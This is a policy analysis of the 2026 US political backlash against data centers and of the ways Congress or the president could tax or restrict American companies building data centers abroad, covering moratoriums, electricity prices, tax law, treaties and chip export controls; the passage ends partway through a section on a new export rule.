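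Data centers also mattered in the bigger races. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Supporters of data centers could have given that answer too, but candidates who criticized the industry did well. In August the Senate Republicans' campaign committee had warned AI companies that the backlash could hurt Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *'Let Data Reign'* (2026). Husted lost to Sherrod Brown, who had called him "the face of data centers". In Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms won the governor's race after campaigning for a statewide pause. Other issues also affected these races, so it's hard to say how many votes data centers changed.

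### Moratoriums

In July, New York became the first state to temporarily ban new hyperscale data centers. Lawmakers in more than a dozen other states considered similar limits. After Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed one, opponents around the country turned to local ballots, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. In September, the board of Loudoun County, the center of Virginia's data center industry, voted to pause new applications, according to a headline on the same page as DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

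The most important halt was in Texas, where developers had been able to get power faster than in most of the country. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, had long welcomed the industry. In 2015 he signed a law that exempts large data centers from sales tax for 20 years. But as rural opposition grew, he imposed two pauses.

The first pause, in August, was on grid connections. Abbott told ERCOT, the state's grid operator, and the state's electricity regulators to approve no new connections until they had audited every data center waiting to connect. Projects had to disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on neighbors or risk losing access to the grid, according to *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026). ERCOT also delayed Batch Zero, its first review of large connection requests as a group.

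Walton (2026) reports in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* that Texas had an estimated 474 gigawatts of connection requests at the time. That is more than eight times the expected capacity of all US data centers at the end of this year. Developers often apply for several sites and build on one, so most of these projects probably won't happen. The pause could delay about 300 large projects but did not cover many others, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026).

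In a second pause, on 21 September, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to issue no permits to data centers until the reviews were complete. Some construction permits still got through the agency's automated filing system. After two advocacy groups noticed, the agency suspended 17 approvals and made developers apply on paper.

This pause lasted only eight weeks. Abbott lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had predicted that he would lift the pause as soon as voting was over. On 13 November his office told the agency that ERCOT had finished collecting information about effects on communities. By 16 November the agency was issuing permits again, and one of the first was an air permit for the power plant at Starbase.

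The halt on grid connections still seems to be in force. Abbott paused approvals pending completion of the audit, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). ERCOT plans to publish its findings on 10 December, and the regulators will discuss them on the 17th. No reports have emerged that approvals have resumed.

Even if they resume right after that meeting, developers may have only about a month, because Hinojosa takes office on 19 January and has promised a moratorium on new permits until the legislature passes protections for residents. New laws would generally not take effect until 1 September 2027. Since winning, she has tried to reassure businesses, telling CNN that she doesn't hate data centers but hates "the way they are taking advantage of Texas", so she might settle for something milder than a full moratorium.

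Local opposition has also delayed many individual projects. The research group Data Center Watch counted $98 billion in projects that opponents had blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. Much of that may still go ahead. In Janesville, Wisconsin, a developer proposed an 11-building campus on the site of a former General Motors factory, but voters have now given themselves a veto over any project there that costs more than $450 million.

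### What do opponents object to?

Voters complained most about energy bills, land use and a lack of local control, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). Others worry about water, or about noise from cooling systems and generators. Many also think they get little in return, because a finished data center employs few people for its size and often pays reduced taxes. The Gilmer Mirror reported in a November headline that Texas cities and counties were giving up $1 billion in local taxes for data centers in exchange for minimal job guarantees.

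Vice President JD Vance blames electricity prices for the backlash against data centers. In August he said that "probably 99%" of it was in places where a data center meant higher bills. He was right that bills matter, but he gave no evidence for the number, and bills can't explain all the complaints about noise, water and land.

A new data center can raise or lower other customers' electricity bills. If the local grid has spare capacity, the data center helps pay for existing power lines and plants, which lowers everyone else's share of the cost. If power is scarce, the extra demand raises prices across the region. And if a utility builds a power plant for a data center that closes early or never opens, other customers can end up paying for the plant.

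There is evidence for both effects. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found that between 2019 and 2024, states where electricity demand grew faster tended to have smaller price increases. Most of that period came before the current boom, though, and the pattern may not last once the spare capacity runs out.

Spare generating capacity seems to have run out in the region managed by PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 states. PJM holds auctions that pay power plants to be available when demand is highest, and utilities pass the cost on to their customers. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion, or 63%, of the cost for 2025–26 to data centers. The region includes northern Virginia and Ohio, so many of the people who voted for limits in November had good reason to blame data centers for at least part of their bills.

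### Trump's answer

Trump thinks communities should bargain over data centers instead of refusing them. At the November briefing he told them, "Make them pay you, make them pay your community ..." according to ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026). In August he had written that the only reason a community wouldn't want data centers was "if they want to end up being backwards and poor".

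Trump cited two deals, one paying $50,000 to teachers in Louisiana and another paying $10,000 per resident somewhere else. The first is real. Schools in Richland Parish, where Meta is building a data center, paid bonuses of $50,935, according to 99.9 KTDY's *Data Center Money Paid $50,935 Bonuses in Richland Parish*. The bonuses totaled $13.76 million, enough for about 270 full bonuses.

*Teachers in Richland Parish are receiving huge bonuses due to tax revenues* (Gallinaro, 2026) reports that the money came from tax revenue tied to the construction, not directly from Meta. A parish can't expect bonuses on this scale every year, because that revenue will probably fall when the building is finished. The school system resisted releasing the bonus records until an attorney sent a letter.

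Trump's other example is probably an offer that the developer NorthPoint made this summer in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania. It promised $10,000 to each household, not each resident, and only if its data center goes ahead. *Everyone in a Pennsylvania town gets $10K if data center is built* (Herzlich 2026, New York Post) puts the total at $45 million. That is about $4,300 for each of the township's 10,460 residents.

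A data center developer offered every household in a Pennsylvania town $10,000, but many still said no, according to the headline of TechSpot's *A developer offered every household in a Pennsylvania town $10,000* (2026). Jeff Fasnacht, a retired teacher who lives near the site, thought the data center would lower his property value by more than $10,000. Another resident, Ed Negra, said most people suspected a bribe, so the offer could backfire.

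Trump may instead have meant De Soto, Kansas. CBS News' *Data center developer offers residents of Kansas town $1,000 each* (2026) describes an offer there that also adds up to $10,000, spread over ten years. Digital Realty would provide it as credits on residents' utility bills and property taxes. This is also only an offer, so Louisiana is the only one of the three places where people have clearly received money.

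Payments could still win over some towns. Money can make up for noise and lower property values if the payment is big enough. But it is less useful against a water shortage, and it won't persuade people who oppose AI itself, such as Hazle residents who fear that AI will eliminate large numbers of jobs. Payments to one town also don't help people elsewhere on the same grid whose bills go up.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

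The administration's main response to the complaint about bills is the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Executives from Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI came to the White House on 4 March 2026 to sign it. According to the official transcript, the Trump administration's *Remarks During a Roundtable Discussion on the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), the companies made five commitments:

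1. They will provide or pay for all the electricity their AI projects need, and build new power stations where possible.
2. They will pay for the upgrades to power lines and other equipment that their demand makes necessary.
3. They will negotiate separate electricity rates with utilities, and pay for the capacity built for them even if they don't use it all.
4. They will invest in the communities where they build, including in jobs and training.
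5. They will use their own equipment to supply backup power to local grids in times of need.

The first three commitments would deal with much of the problem if the companies kept them. The third is especially useful because it protects other customers if a data center closes early. It could also become legally binding, since a company would normally sign a contract with the utility, and state regulators oversee the rates. But the pledge itself appears to be voluntary, and Trump mentioned no deadline or penalty when he described the commitments.

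Timing is a weakness because a data center that starts running before its new power plant does will still raise electricity prices in a region that is short of power. Trump told the companies they would get approval for their plants within two to four weeks, but he can't guarantee that for permits that a state agency issues, as the pause in Texas showed. He also acknowledged that lower electricity costs would "take a little time".

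Neither the White House nor the companies seem to have reported publicly what the pledge has delivered. The power plant at Starbase is the kind of project Trump had in mind, but it only got its air permit in November. In Louisiana, state regulators approved three gas-fired plants for Meta's data center in August 2025, before the pledge existed. ABC News reports that some tech companies have promised in recent months to accept fewer tax breaks and keep fewer secrets, so they evidently don't think the pledge has satisfied the public.

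If Google moved its Finnish project to the United States, the pledge would require Google to provide or pay for all the project's power.

### How much power is €13 billion worth of data centers?

The cost per gigawatt of other projects gives a rough idea of how much power Google's Finnish sites will use. According to *Meta expands Louisiana data center in $50B AI push, boosting rural community* (Compton, 2026), Meta's Louisiana site will cost $50 billion for 5 gigawatts of capacity, or $10 billion per gigawatt. The proposed Janesville campus would cost the same per gigawatt, at $8 billion for 800 megawatts, based on the description in Ballotpedia (2026).

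These prices are too low to include all the AI chips. In August 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang estimated that a gigawatt of AI data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion, including equipment. The size of Google's €13 billion (about $15 billion) project could therefore vary widely depending on how much of the money is for chips.

| What the money covers | Cost per gigawatt | Power for $15 billion |
|---|---|---|
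| Little or no AI equipment (Meta and Janesville) | $10 billion | 1.5 gigawatts |
| Buildings and AI chips (Huang's estimate) | $50–60 billion | 0.25–0.3 gigawatts |

The true figure is probably in between, since Google is also paying for the expansion at Hamina and may install some of the equipment after 2028. Even 1.5 gigawatts would be under 3% of the 56 gigawatts that US data centers are expected to have at the end of this year. It would be 30% of the capacity of Meta's site in Louisiana.

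This is harder to compare with what is under construction now, because no recent national total in gigawatts seems to be public. The real estate firm CBRE counted about 6.3 gigawatts under construction at the end of 2024, but only in the main markets for rented data centers. Bragg's December 2025 count of almost 3,000 data centers planned or under construction doesn't include their size.

Moving all the foreign projects to the United States would add much more demand. Amazon's announced investments in six countries come to about $21 billion a year. At Meta's cost per gigawatt, that would add as much as 2 gigawatts of demand each year. Microsoft's and Google's projects would add more, although some of this capacity could not move.

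### Do willing states have enough room?

Some states still want data centers. In July Louisiana's governor, Jeff Landry, cited Meta's decision to spend another $40 billion there as proof that his economic strategy was working, Hawkins reports in *Meta is investing $40B more to expand Richland Parish data center project* (2026). Meta is also spending over $1 billion on local infrastructure and will offer scholarships to all graduates of Richland Parish's high schools, the Indian news agency ANI reports in *Meta Expands Louisiana Data Centre to 5GW, Launches Scholarships* (2026).

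Trump made the same point in August, saying of data centers, "There are plenty of places that want it," as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump sends message to governors, mayors on AI data centers* (2026). He has a good case, since the November votes covered only 41 local measures in a country with thousands of towns and counties. If Google needed 1.5 gigawatts for training, it would only have to find one state as willing as Louisiana.

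A state's willingness to host data centers can change quickly. Texas was among the most welcoming states until this summer, and in November 2025 Governor Abbott celebrated a $40 billion Google investment there. A year later, 23 of the state's senators back a bill to repeal the tax break he signed. A company choosing a site today has to guess what voters will think when it applies for its last permits, perhaps several years from now.

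Forcing foreign projects home would probably make the conflict worse. These projects would need the same turbines, electrical equipment and skilled workers as the American projects already under way. If those are the bottleneck, every data center that moved home could delay another one, and the United States would have more applications without much more computing power. In regions already short of electricity, the added demand would raise prices further.

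The tax would also make a refusal more harmful to a company. At present, Google can build in Finland if American towns refuse it. If Trump closed off that option, towns willing to host a data center could demand more money, which fits his advice to take the money. Companies would also have more reason to keep pressing places that had refused, and state politicians would have more reason to side with the residents.

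## How could Congress tax data centers abroad?

Congress could tax foreign data centers in several ways, but no member appears to have introduced a bill to do so. US law already favors building at home. A company that buys $10 billion of servers can deduct the whole cost in the first year if it installs them in the United States, but only $1 billion if it installs them abroad. A 10% tax on the purchase would add $1 billion to the cost of building abroad. A tax on the profits would probably raise much less, especially in a country like Finland that already taxes them. Companies could avoid most of these taxes by renting data centers from foreign owners.

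### The power to tax

Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power to "lay and collect Taxes", and bills to raise revenue have to start in the House of Representatives. The Senate can amend them, and the president can sign or veto the final bill. Trump therefore can't create a new tax by himself, though he may have other ways to make companies pay, such as tariffs or emergency powers.

Congress can tax American companies on what they do abroad. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld a tax on American shareholders' portion of profits that foreign companies had earned but not paid out.

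A yearly tax on owning a data center might count as a "direct" tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. A tax on an act, such as buying or building a data center, is less likely to count as direct. The Constitution also forbids taxes on exports, so companies could challenge a tax on foreign construction if it covered servers shipped from the United States. In 1996 the Supreme Court struck down a tax on insurance for exported goods because it violated this ban.

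### Would Congress pass it?

Republicans control both chambers until 3 January 2027, but they would have to write and pass a bill within a month. After that, Trump will need Democratic votes. Democrats had won 253 of the 435 House seats by 5 November, with 27 races undecided (Rosenberg and Rainey, *Dems Put Wealth Taxes on the Agenda*, 2026). They also won the Senate, PBS News reported on election night (*Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races*, 2026).

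A tax bill would normally start in the House Ways and Means Committee, which Richard Neal of Massachusetts is poised to chair, according to *House Ways and Means Chairmanship Puts Richard Neal at Center* (Bramwell, 2026). Ron Wyden of Oregon, the top Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, will probably chair that committee.

CPA Practice Advisor's *2026 Midterm Elections Shift Control of Congress, Reshaping Tax Policy Outlook* (2026) says sweeping tax bills are less likely after the election, but targeted bipartisan ones are possible. A tax on data centers abroad could be narrow enough to qualify. It would usually need 60 votes in the Senate, unless Democrats put the tax in a budget bill that can pass with a simple majority.

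Democrats have already proposed several data center taxes, but they were thinking mainly of data centers in the United States:

- In July, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced a bill to stop companies from immediately deducting the cost of equipment for AI data centers. It makes an exception for buildings with a high environmental rating.
- In September, three House Democrats proposed ending the same deduction for data centers, along with tax benefits for investing in poorer areas, according to Congressman Chris Pappas' *Pappas Helps Introduce New Legislation to Stop Tax Giveaways for Data Centers* (2026).
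- Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon wants a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on the electricity that larger data centers use. She expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*.
- Wyden wants to remove several tax breaks and add a tax on data centers' receipts at a "low single-digit" rate. This is less aggressive than the national moratorium on construction that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want, notes Becker (2026), in *Wyden proposes new taxes on data centers*.

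Wyden's staff considered foreign sites because they worried that companies might move abroad to avoid the new tax. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), published in August, left open how to treat foreign data centers that serve American customers. Wyden released draft legal text in October, but the announcement, the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), did not mention foreign sites. A rule for sites that serve Americans would probably miss most of Google's Finnish project, since Google says the project will serve Europeans.

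Trump wants more data centers in the United States, while many Democrats have just won elections by promising to limit them. A tax that moved foreign projects to Ohio or Georgia would be awkward for those members. But Democrats have also long complained that the tax code rewards companies for moving work abroad. Several have backed the No Tax Breaks for Outsourcing Act, which would tax the profits of all foreign subsidiaries, including those that run data centers, at the full US rate.

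In September 2025 Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, proposed a similar measure, a 25% tax on payments to foreigners for services that benefit American consumers.

Trump could accept Wyden's tax on data centers in the US if Democrats agreed to extend it to those abroad. Both sides could claim a victory, but a uniform rate would give companies no new reason to build in the US.

### How the law taxes a foreign data center now

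Large US companies usually own foreign data centers through local subsidiaries. US law treats a foreign company as a controlled foreign corporation if American shareholders who each own at least 10% of it together own more than half. Those shareholders are taxed on the company's profits every year, even if it pays no dividend.

Congress created the main version of this tax in 2017 and called it GILTI, for "global intangible low-taxed income". It is a minimum tax that tops up what the company pays abroad. The 2025 tax law, known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, renamed it "net CFC tested income" and made three important changes that took effect at the start of 2026.

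The first change raised the effective rate on this income from 10.5% to 12.6%. A corporation can now deduct 40% of the income, down from 50%, and pays the normal 21% rate on the rest.

Congress also raised the credit for foreign taxes, so a company can subtract 90% of the income tax its subsidiary pays abroad, instead of 80%. It owes nothing more to the United States once the foreign rate reaches 14%, because 90% of 14% is 12.6%, the US rate on that income. It can't save unused credits for another year.

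The third change matters most for data centers. Until the end of 2025, a company could exclude from this tax a yearly return of 10% on its subsidiaries' buildings and equipment, less some of their interest costs. A subsidiary with $10 billion of new servers could earn up to $1 billion that year before the tax applied. By abolishing the exclusion, Congress has already removed one tax advantage of putting servers abroad.

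The table shows the tax on $1 billion of profit under the 2026 rules. It leaves out US state taxes and assumes the foreign country and the United States calculate the profit the same way.

| Where the data center is | Foreign tax | US federal tax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, at 20% | $200 million | $0 | $200 million |
| A country with a 10% tax | $100 million | $36 million | $136 million |
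| A country with no profit tax | $0 | $126 million | $126 million |
| United States, serving Americans | $0 | $210 million | $210 million |
| United States, serving foreigners | $0 | About $140 million | About $140 million |

The last row is lower because another deduction cuts the rate to about 14% on qualifying income from foreign customers. If Google served Europeans from Virginia instead of Finland, it might therefore pay less tax on the profits. Finland plans to cut its rate to 18% in 2027, which would still be above 14%. Google evidently didn't choose Finland for low taxes on profits.

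### A $10 billion purchase at home and abroad

US tax law lets companies deduct the cost of equipment faster if they use it at home. A company can deduct 100% of the cost in the year it starts using the equipment (Bradford Tax Institute, *Internal Revenue Code Section 168(k)(10)(A)*), and the 2025 law made this permanent for equipment bought after 19 January 2025. Equipment used mainly outside the country does not qualify, so companies must deduct its cost more slowly under the "alternative depreciation system" (Bradford Tax Institute, *Internal Revenue Code Section 168(g)*).

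The slower schedule spreads the deductions for computers evenly over five years. The tax code treats most equipment as if the company started using it halfway through the first year, so the company gets half a year's deduction in the first year and the other half in the sixth.

Suppose a US company buys $10 billion of servers and has $10 billion of taxable profit before deducting their cost. It owns the servers directly, even if they are abroad, and pays the normal 21% rate. The example leaves out foreign and state taxes and the 15% minimum tax on very large corporations.

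| | Servers in the United States | Servers abroad |
|---|---|---|
| First-year deduction | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Taxable profit left | $0 | $9 billion |
| First-year federal tax | $0 | $1.89 billion |
| Deductions in the next five years | $0 | $9 billion |
| Tax saved over all six years | $2.1 billion | $2.1 billion |

The company saves the same amount of tax in both places, but it gets the savings sooner at home. At a discount rate of 8% a year, the delay abroad costs it about $360 million, or 3.6% of the purchase price.

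The deduction schedule matters less if a foreign subsidiary owns the servers, because the United States taxes the subsidiary's income at only 12.6%. In Finland, the credit for Finnish tax already cancels the US bill, so a faster US deduction would be worth nothing.

Companies normally depreciate a commercial building over 39 years if it is in the United States and 40 years if it is abroad, so buildings make little difference to the comparison.

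The Democratic bills to end the immediate deduction would therefore work against Trump's aim. Under Warner's bill, the company in the example would go back to the ordinary US schedule for computers and could deduct $2 billion in the first year. The advantage of building at home would shrink from about $360 million to just under $100 million.

*New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, by Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson of the Tax Foundation, warns that the Warner and Wyden plans could drive investment overseas because neither covers foreign sites. The Tax Foundation is a think tank that generally favors lower taxes on investment. In the example, losing the immediate deduction would cost a company about 2.6% of the equipment's price, which seems too little to move many projects abroad when they already have land and power.

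Lautz and colleagues estimate that Warner's bill would raise $29.9 billion from 2027 to 2036, nearly all of it in the first five years. From 2034 it would lose money each year, because companies would then take deductions that they would otherwise have taken earlier.

### A tax on construction

An excise is a tax on a particular product or activity. Congress could charge US companies 10% of what they spend on building and equipping foreign data centers. The company in the example would owe $1 billion on its servers. If it could deduct the charge from its US income, the tax would cost it about $790 million. Congress could forbid the deduction, as it did for the tax on stock buybacks.

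If the excise applied only to construction in the ordinary sense, the company would owe nothing on $10 billion of servers.

A 10% excise would cost a company about as much as a year's delay. Jensen Huang estimates that a 100-megawatt AI data center would cost $5 billion to $6 billion, so the tax would be $500 million to $600 million. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a year's delay would cost about $550 million. A company that would have to wait two extra years for power in the United States would be better off building abroad and paying the tax.

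A 10% excise on Google's Finnish project would come to as much as €1.3 billion. Alphabet could easily afford this, so Congress would probably need a higher rate to stop the project.

The Interest Equalization Tax is a good precedent for taxing data centers abroad. President John F. Kennedy proposed it in July 1963 to slow the flow of dollars out of the country. It was an excise of up to 15% on Americans who bought foreign shares and bonds. Congress passed it in September 1964 and applied it from the day after Kennedy's announcement, so investors owed tax on purchases they had made before it became law.

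A company building abroad today can't be sure it is safe from a tax just because Congress hasn't passed one. But exceptions and avoidance weakened the 1963 tax and could weaken a similar one. The government exempted many Canadian securities and investments in poorer countries, and much of the foreign borrowing that used to happen in New York moved to London. The tax also exempted Americans who bought at least 10% of a foreign company, so it would not have applied to Google's subsidiary.

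### A higher rate on foreign computing profits

Congress could instead add 10 percentage points to the tax on profits from foreign data centers. The effect would depend on how profitable the data centers are and how much foreign tax they already pay.

Suppose the $10 billion of servers belong to a foreign subsidiary that earns $1 billion a year for five years after deducting $2 billion a year in depreciation. An extra 10 percentage points of US tax would raise $100 million a year in a country with no profit tax. In Finland it would raise only $46 million, because the total US rate would be 22.6% and the credit for Finnish tax would cover 18 points of it. To collect the full $100 million in Finland, Congress would have to stop companies from using the credit against the new charge.

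Companies could also report less profit in the subsidiary. Google's Finnish subsidiary might own the servers while another Google company sells the AI service. The subsidiary would bill that company a fee for computing, perhaps its costs plus a modest markup. If the data center cost $3 billion a year to run, including depreciation, an 8% markup would leave a taxable profit of $240 million, and a 10% charge would raise at most $24 million. The tax authorities can challenge the fee only if it differs from what independent companies would agree to.

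Wyden's staff saw this problem with their own tax. Under their plan, the biggest operators would pay tax on their actual receipts or an estimated minimum, whichever was higher. The minimum would be the cost of equipment, rent, wages and electricity, plus a profit margin typical of the technology industry. Congress could use the same method for data centers abroad.

A tax on receipts would apply even to a data center that lost money. Lautz and colleagues calculate that a 4% tax on receipts can take 40% of a company's profit, or 200% if its margin is thin enough. In the example, where annual receipts are $4 billion, the tax would take $160 million, or 16% of the profit. The same low rate could therefore burden some companies much more than others.

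### The loss of deductions or credits

Congress could cut companies' deductions to raise their taxes without creating a new tax. Companies already don't get an immediate deduction for equipment they use abroad, but Congress could reduce the ordinary depreciation they get instead.

A US company that owned the servers directly and lost 10% of its deductions would pay an extra $210 million over six years. It would pay nothing extra if a Finnish subsidiary owned them, because its credits would still cover the US tax. If the subsidiary earned $1 billion a year after $2 billion of depreciation, Congress would have to disallow more than a fifth of the depreciation before the company owed any extra US tax.

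Congress could also deny credits for tax paid to Finland. This would be simple, and the United States already does it for taxes paid to a few hostile governments. The company in the example would owe about $101 million more a year, assuming it could still deduct the Finnish tax as an expense. If the data center were in a country with no profit tax, the company would owe nothing extra. The penalty would therefore be heaviest in allied countries with normal tax systems and lightest in tax havens.

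The table compares the extra US tax over five years. It assumes the same $10 billion of servers, $1 billion of annual profit and ownership through a foreign subsidiary.

| New penalty | In Finland | In a country with no profit tax |
|---|---|---|
| 10% excise on the equipment | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 10 extra points on profits, with the foreign tax credit | $230 million | $500 million |
| 10 extra points on profits, without the credit | $500 million | $500 million |
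| Loss of 10% of depreciation | $0 | $126 million |
| Loss of all depreciation | About $990 million | $1.26 billion |
| Loss of the foreign tax credit | About $504 million | $0 |

The excise tax fits Trump's description best. It raises the most money of the 10% options, doesn't depend on reported profits, and applies at the start of a project, when the company can still change its plans.

A harsher option would be to take away the immediate deduction for a company's American equipment if it also built abroad. On $10 billion of American servers, this would add $1.68 billion to the company's first-year tax, though the company would get the money back through later deductions. Companies could not easily avoid the change by reorganizing a foreign subsidiary, but it would penalize the American construction that Trump wants.

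### Ways around the tax

The easiest way to avoid an excise on construction is to rent, as Microsoft does in Portugal. The United States can't easily tax the British company that supplies the equipment there.

Wyden's staff drafted rules for similar arrangements in the United States. Their minimum-receipts rule would apply to any data center that sold more than half its services to one customer, if that customer spent at least $2 billion a year on data centers. It would also apply where a large company avoided formal ownership by guaranteeing the rent or the debt. These are good tests of who controls a data center. But Wyden's tax falls on the operator, so if the operator was foreign, Congress would have to tax the customer instead.

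Taxing the rent would do this. If the subsidiary in the example were an independent landlord, it might charge Microsoft $4 billion a year. A 10% tax on that would come to $2 billion over five years, twice as much as the excise on buying the servers, because the rent also covers electricity, staff and the landlord's profit. That would give companies a reason to own their sites again. A fair system would need a lower rate for rent and an exemption for companies that rent only a few servers.

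Selling part of a foreign subsidiary to foreign investors would help a US company avoid taxes on profits. If Google sold half of its Finnish subsidiary to a Finnish investor, American shareholders would no longer own more than half of it, and the current minimum tax wouldn't apply. Google could usually receive its share of the dividends free of US tax as well. It would give up half the profits and some control, so it probably wouldn't sell to avoid a small tax, but it might to avoid a large new penalty. Congress could respond by taxing any US company that owns at least 10% of a foreign data center on its share of the profits.

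Most existing companies could not avoid the tax by moving their headquarters abroad. For tax purposes, a company is American if it is incorporated in the United States, wherever its executives work. A company could create a new foreign parent, but a 2004 law generally treats that parent as American if the company's old shareholders own at least 80% of it. If they own between 60% and 80%, other penalties apply.

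Alphabet was worth about $3.35 trillion in November. For its shareholders to own less than 80% of a combined company, it would have to merge with a foreign company worth more than about $840 billion. For them to own less than 60%, the foreign company would have to be worth over $2.2 trillion. Very few companies are that large. A new AI company could incorporate in London or Toronto from the start, so a harsh tax might do more to keep future companies from incorporating in the United States than to make Alphabet leave.

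### What tax experts have said

No tax specialist appears to have published an analysis of Trump's threat, probably because there is no proposal to analyze. The closest expert work, from August, covers the Democratic plans.

Lautz and colleagues want the tax code to treat industries alike, letting companies deduct their investments and then taxing the profits. They worry about losing American data centers, but a special tax on foreign ones would break that principle. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also warned that blocking data centers at home would send them overseas, Leddy reports. He would end the industry's subsidies and predicted that companies would still build.

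The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a left-leaning think tank, wants a broader reform of how the United States taxes profits that companies hold in tax havens. That reform would do little to bring home a data center in Finland, which isn't a tax haven. The institute might also support a higher rate on foreign profits in general.

Gordon and Patel argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that lawmakers should decide what they want to achieve before choosing a tax. Trump faces the same decision, because a tax that stopped all foreign construction would raise no revenue. If he wants revenue, the rate has to be low enough for companies to keep building abroad.

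### Conflicts with tax treaties

Income tax treaties would not stop most versions of the tax, because they generally let the United States tax its own companies as if the treaties did not exist. The United States has these treaties with many of the countries where its companies are building data centers, including Finland, Germany, Spain, India and Japan, but not with Malaysia.

That rule has an exception for double taxation. In its treaty with Finland, the United States promises to give American companies credit for Finnish income tax. Congress can change the details of the credit, but ending it for data centers would probably break the promise. Charging the extra 10 points without a credit could also break it if they counted as an income tax. An excise on construction would be safer, because the credit article covers income taxes.

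The treaties also generally prevent the United States from taxing a Finnish company's business profits unless the company has a fixed place of business in the United States. Congress would therefore have to tax Google's American parent rather than its Finnish subsidiary, as it already does with the minimum tax. Requiring Microsoft to withhold a tax from its payments to a British operator could also violate the treaty with the United Kingdom, if the tax was really on the operator's income.

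Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law that clearly conflicts with it, and American courts will follow the later law. Finland could then complain or end the treaty, but it couldn't make the United States refund the tax.

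## What could the president do without Congress?

Trump could probably stop an American company from filling a foreign data center with AI chips, but he probably couldn't tax the company for doing it. Export-control law lets his administration block the export of the chips, and emergency powers might let him ban the whole project, but neither lets him charge for permission. Inquisitr's *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on companies building data centers abroad* (2026) describes his remarks as outlining a tax rather than a complete ban, and a tax would be harder for him to impose alone.

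No detailed legal analysis of the threat seems to be public, so the lawyers' views here come from disputes about similar measures. The table ranks the president's tools by a rough judgment of their combined legal strength and reach, using Google's Finnish project as the test case.

| Tool | Would it reach Google in Finland? | Could it raise money? | Speed | Legal strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Export licenses for AI chips | Yes, through the chips | Only fines | Days | Strong |
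| 2. Emergency ban under IEEPA | Yes, the whole project | Only fines | Days | Fair, but untested against allies |
| 3. Ending a company's exemption from chip tariffs | Indirectly, through its US sites | Yes | Weeks | Fair |
| 4. Informal pressure | Yes, if Google gives in | Possibly | Immediate | No legal force |
| 5. Routing chips through the US to tax them | Yes | Yes | Months | Weak |
| 6. Outbound-investment rules | No | Only fines | Months | Strong, but only for China and a few other countries |
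| 7. A tariff or fee under IEEPA | No | No | None | The Supreme Court has ruled out the tariff |

### Export licenses

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president control exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and decides on licenses to export controlled goods.

These controls apply to AI chips even outside the United States. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes them, mostly in Taiwan, using some American technology. BIS can therefore require a license for a chip that goes straight from Taiwan to Finland.

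Google doesn't need such a license for Finland today. If BIS required one and refused to grant it, Google could still clear the land, put up the buildings and connect the power, because the act gives BIS no general control over construction. But the buildings would be little use for AI without the chips.

BIS can act quickly because it can tell a single company by letter that it now needs an export license, without publishing a rule. In April 2025 it did this to Nvidia for the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion.

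Companies have little chance of stopping BIS in court. The 2018 act exempts export controls from most of the law that normally lets companies challenge federal rules. A company could still argue that BIS had violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers under the act, but judges rarely second-guess the government on national security.

The best argument against using the act in Finland is that keeping construction jobs at home is neither a national security nor a foreign policy goal. Congress told the government to use export controls only as far as necessary for those two purposes, and after considering the effect on the American economy. The administration could answer that the same act describes American leadership in technology as a national security requirement. A court would probably accept that answer if BIS explained it carefully in writing, but might not if the only record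 was Trump talking about jobs.

The act also forbids BIS from charging fees for license applications, so an export license could work as a ban or a limit, but not as a tax. The government can fine a company that ships without a license up to twice the value of the transaction.

### The November 2026 chip rule

Four days before Trump's threat, BIS announced a rule that makes chip exports harder for many foreign companies but mostly spares American ones. Its two main parts treat American companies differently.

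The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a license for advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides a lot of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the companies' ultimate parent is based in one of those places. The bureau reviews each application on its merits.

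The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, explains that BIS adds up the computing power of data centers that work together as one. An H100 chip counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, less than 1% of the estimated capacity of Huawei's campus at Horinger.

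This part does not exempt American operators. If Google rented 1,000 H100s in Finland to a Chinese company, the supplier would need a license for the chips. If the Chinese company became a customer after the chips arrived, whoever owned or ran the data center would need one. Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that pick products for online shoppers, is exempt if the companies report it.

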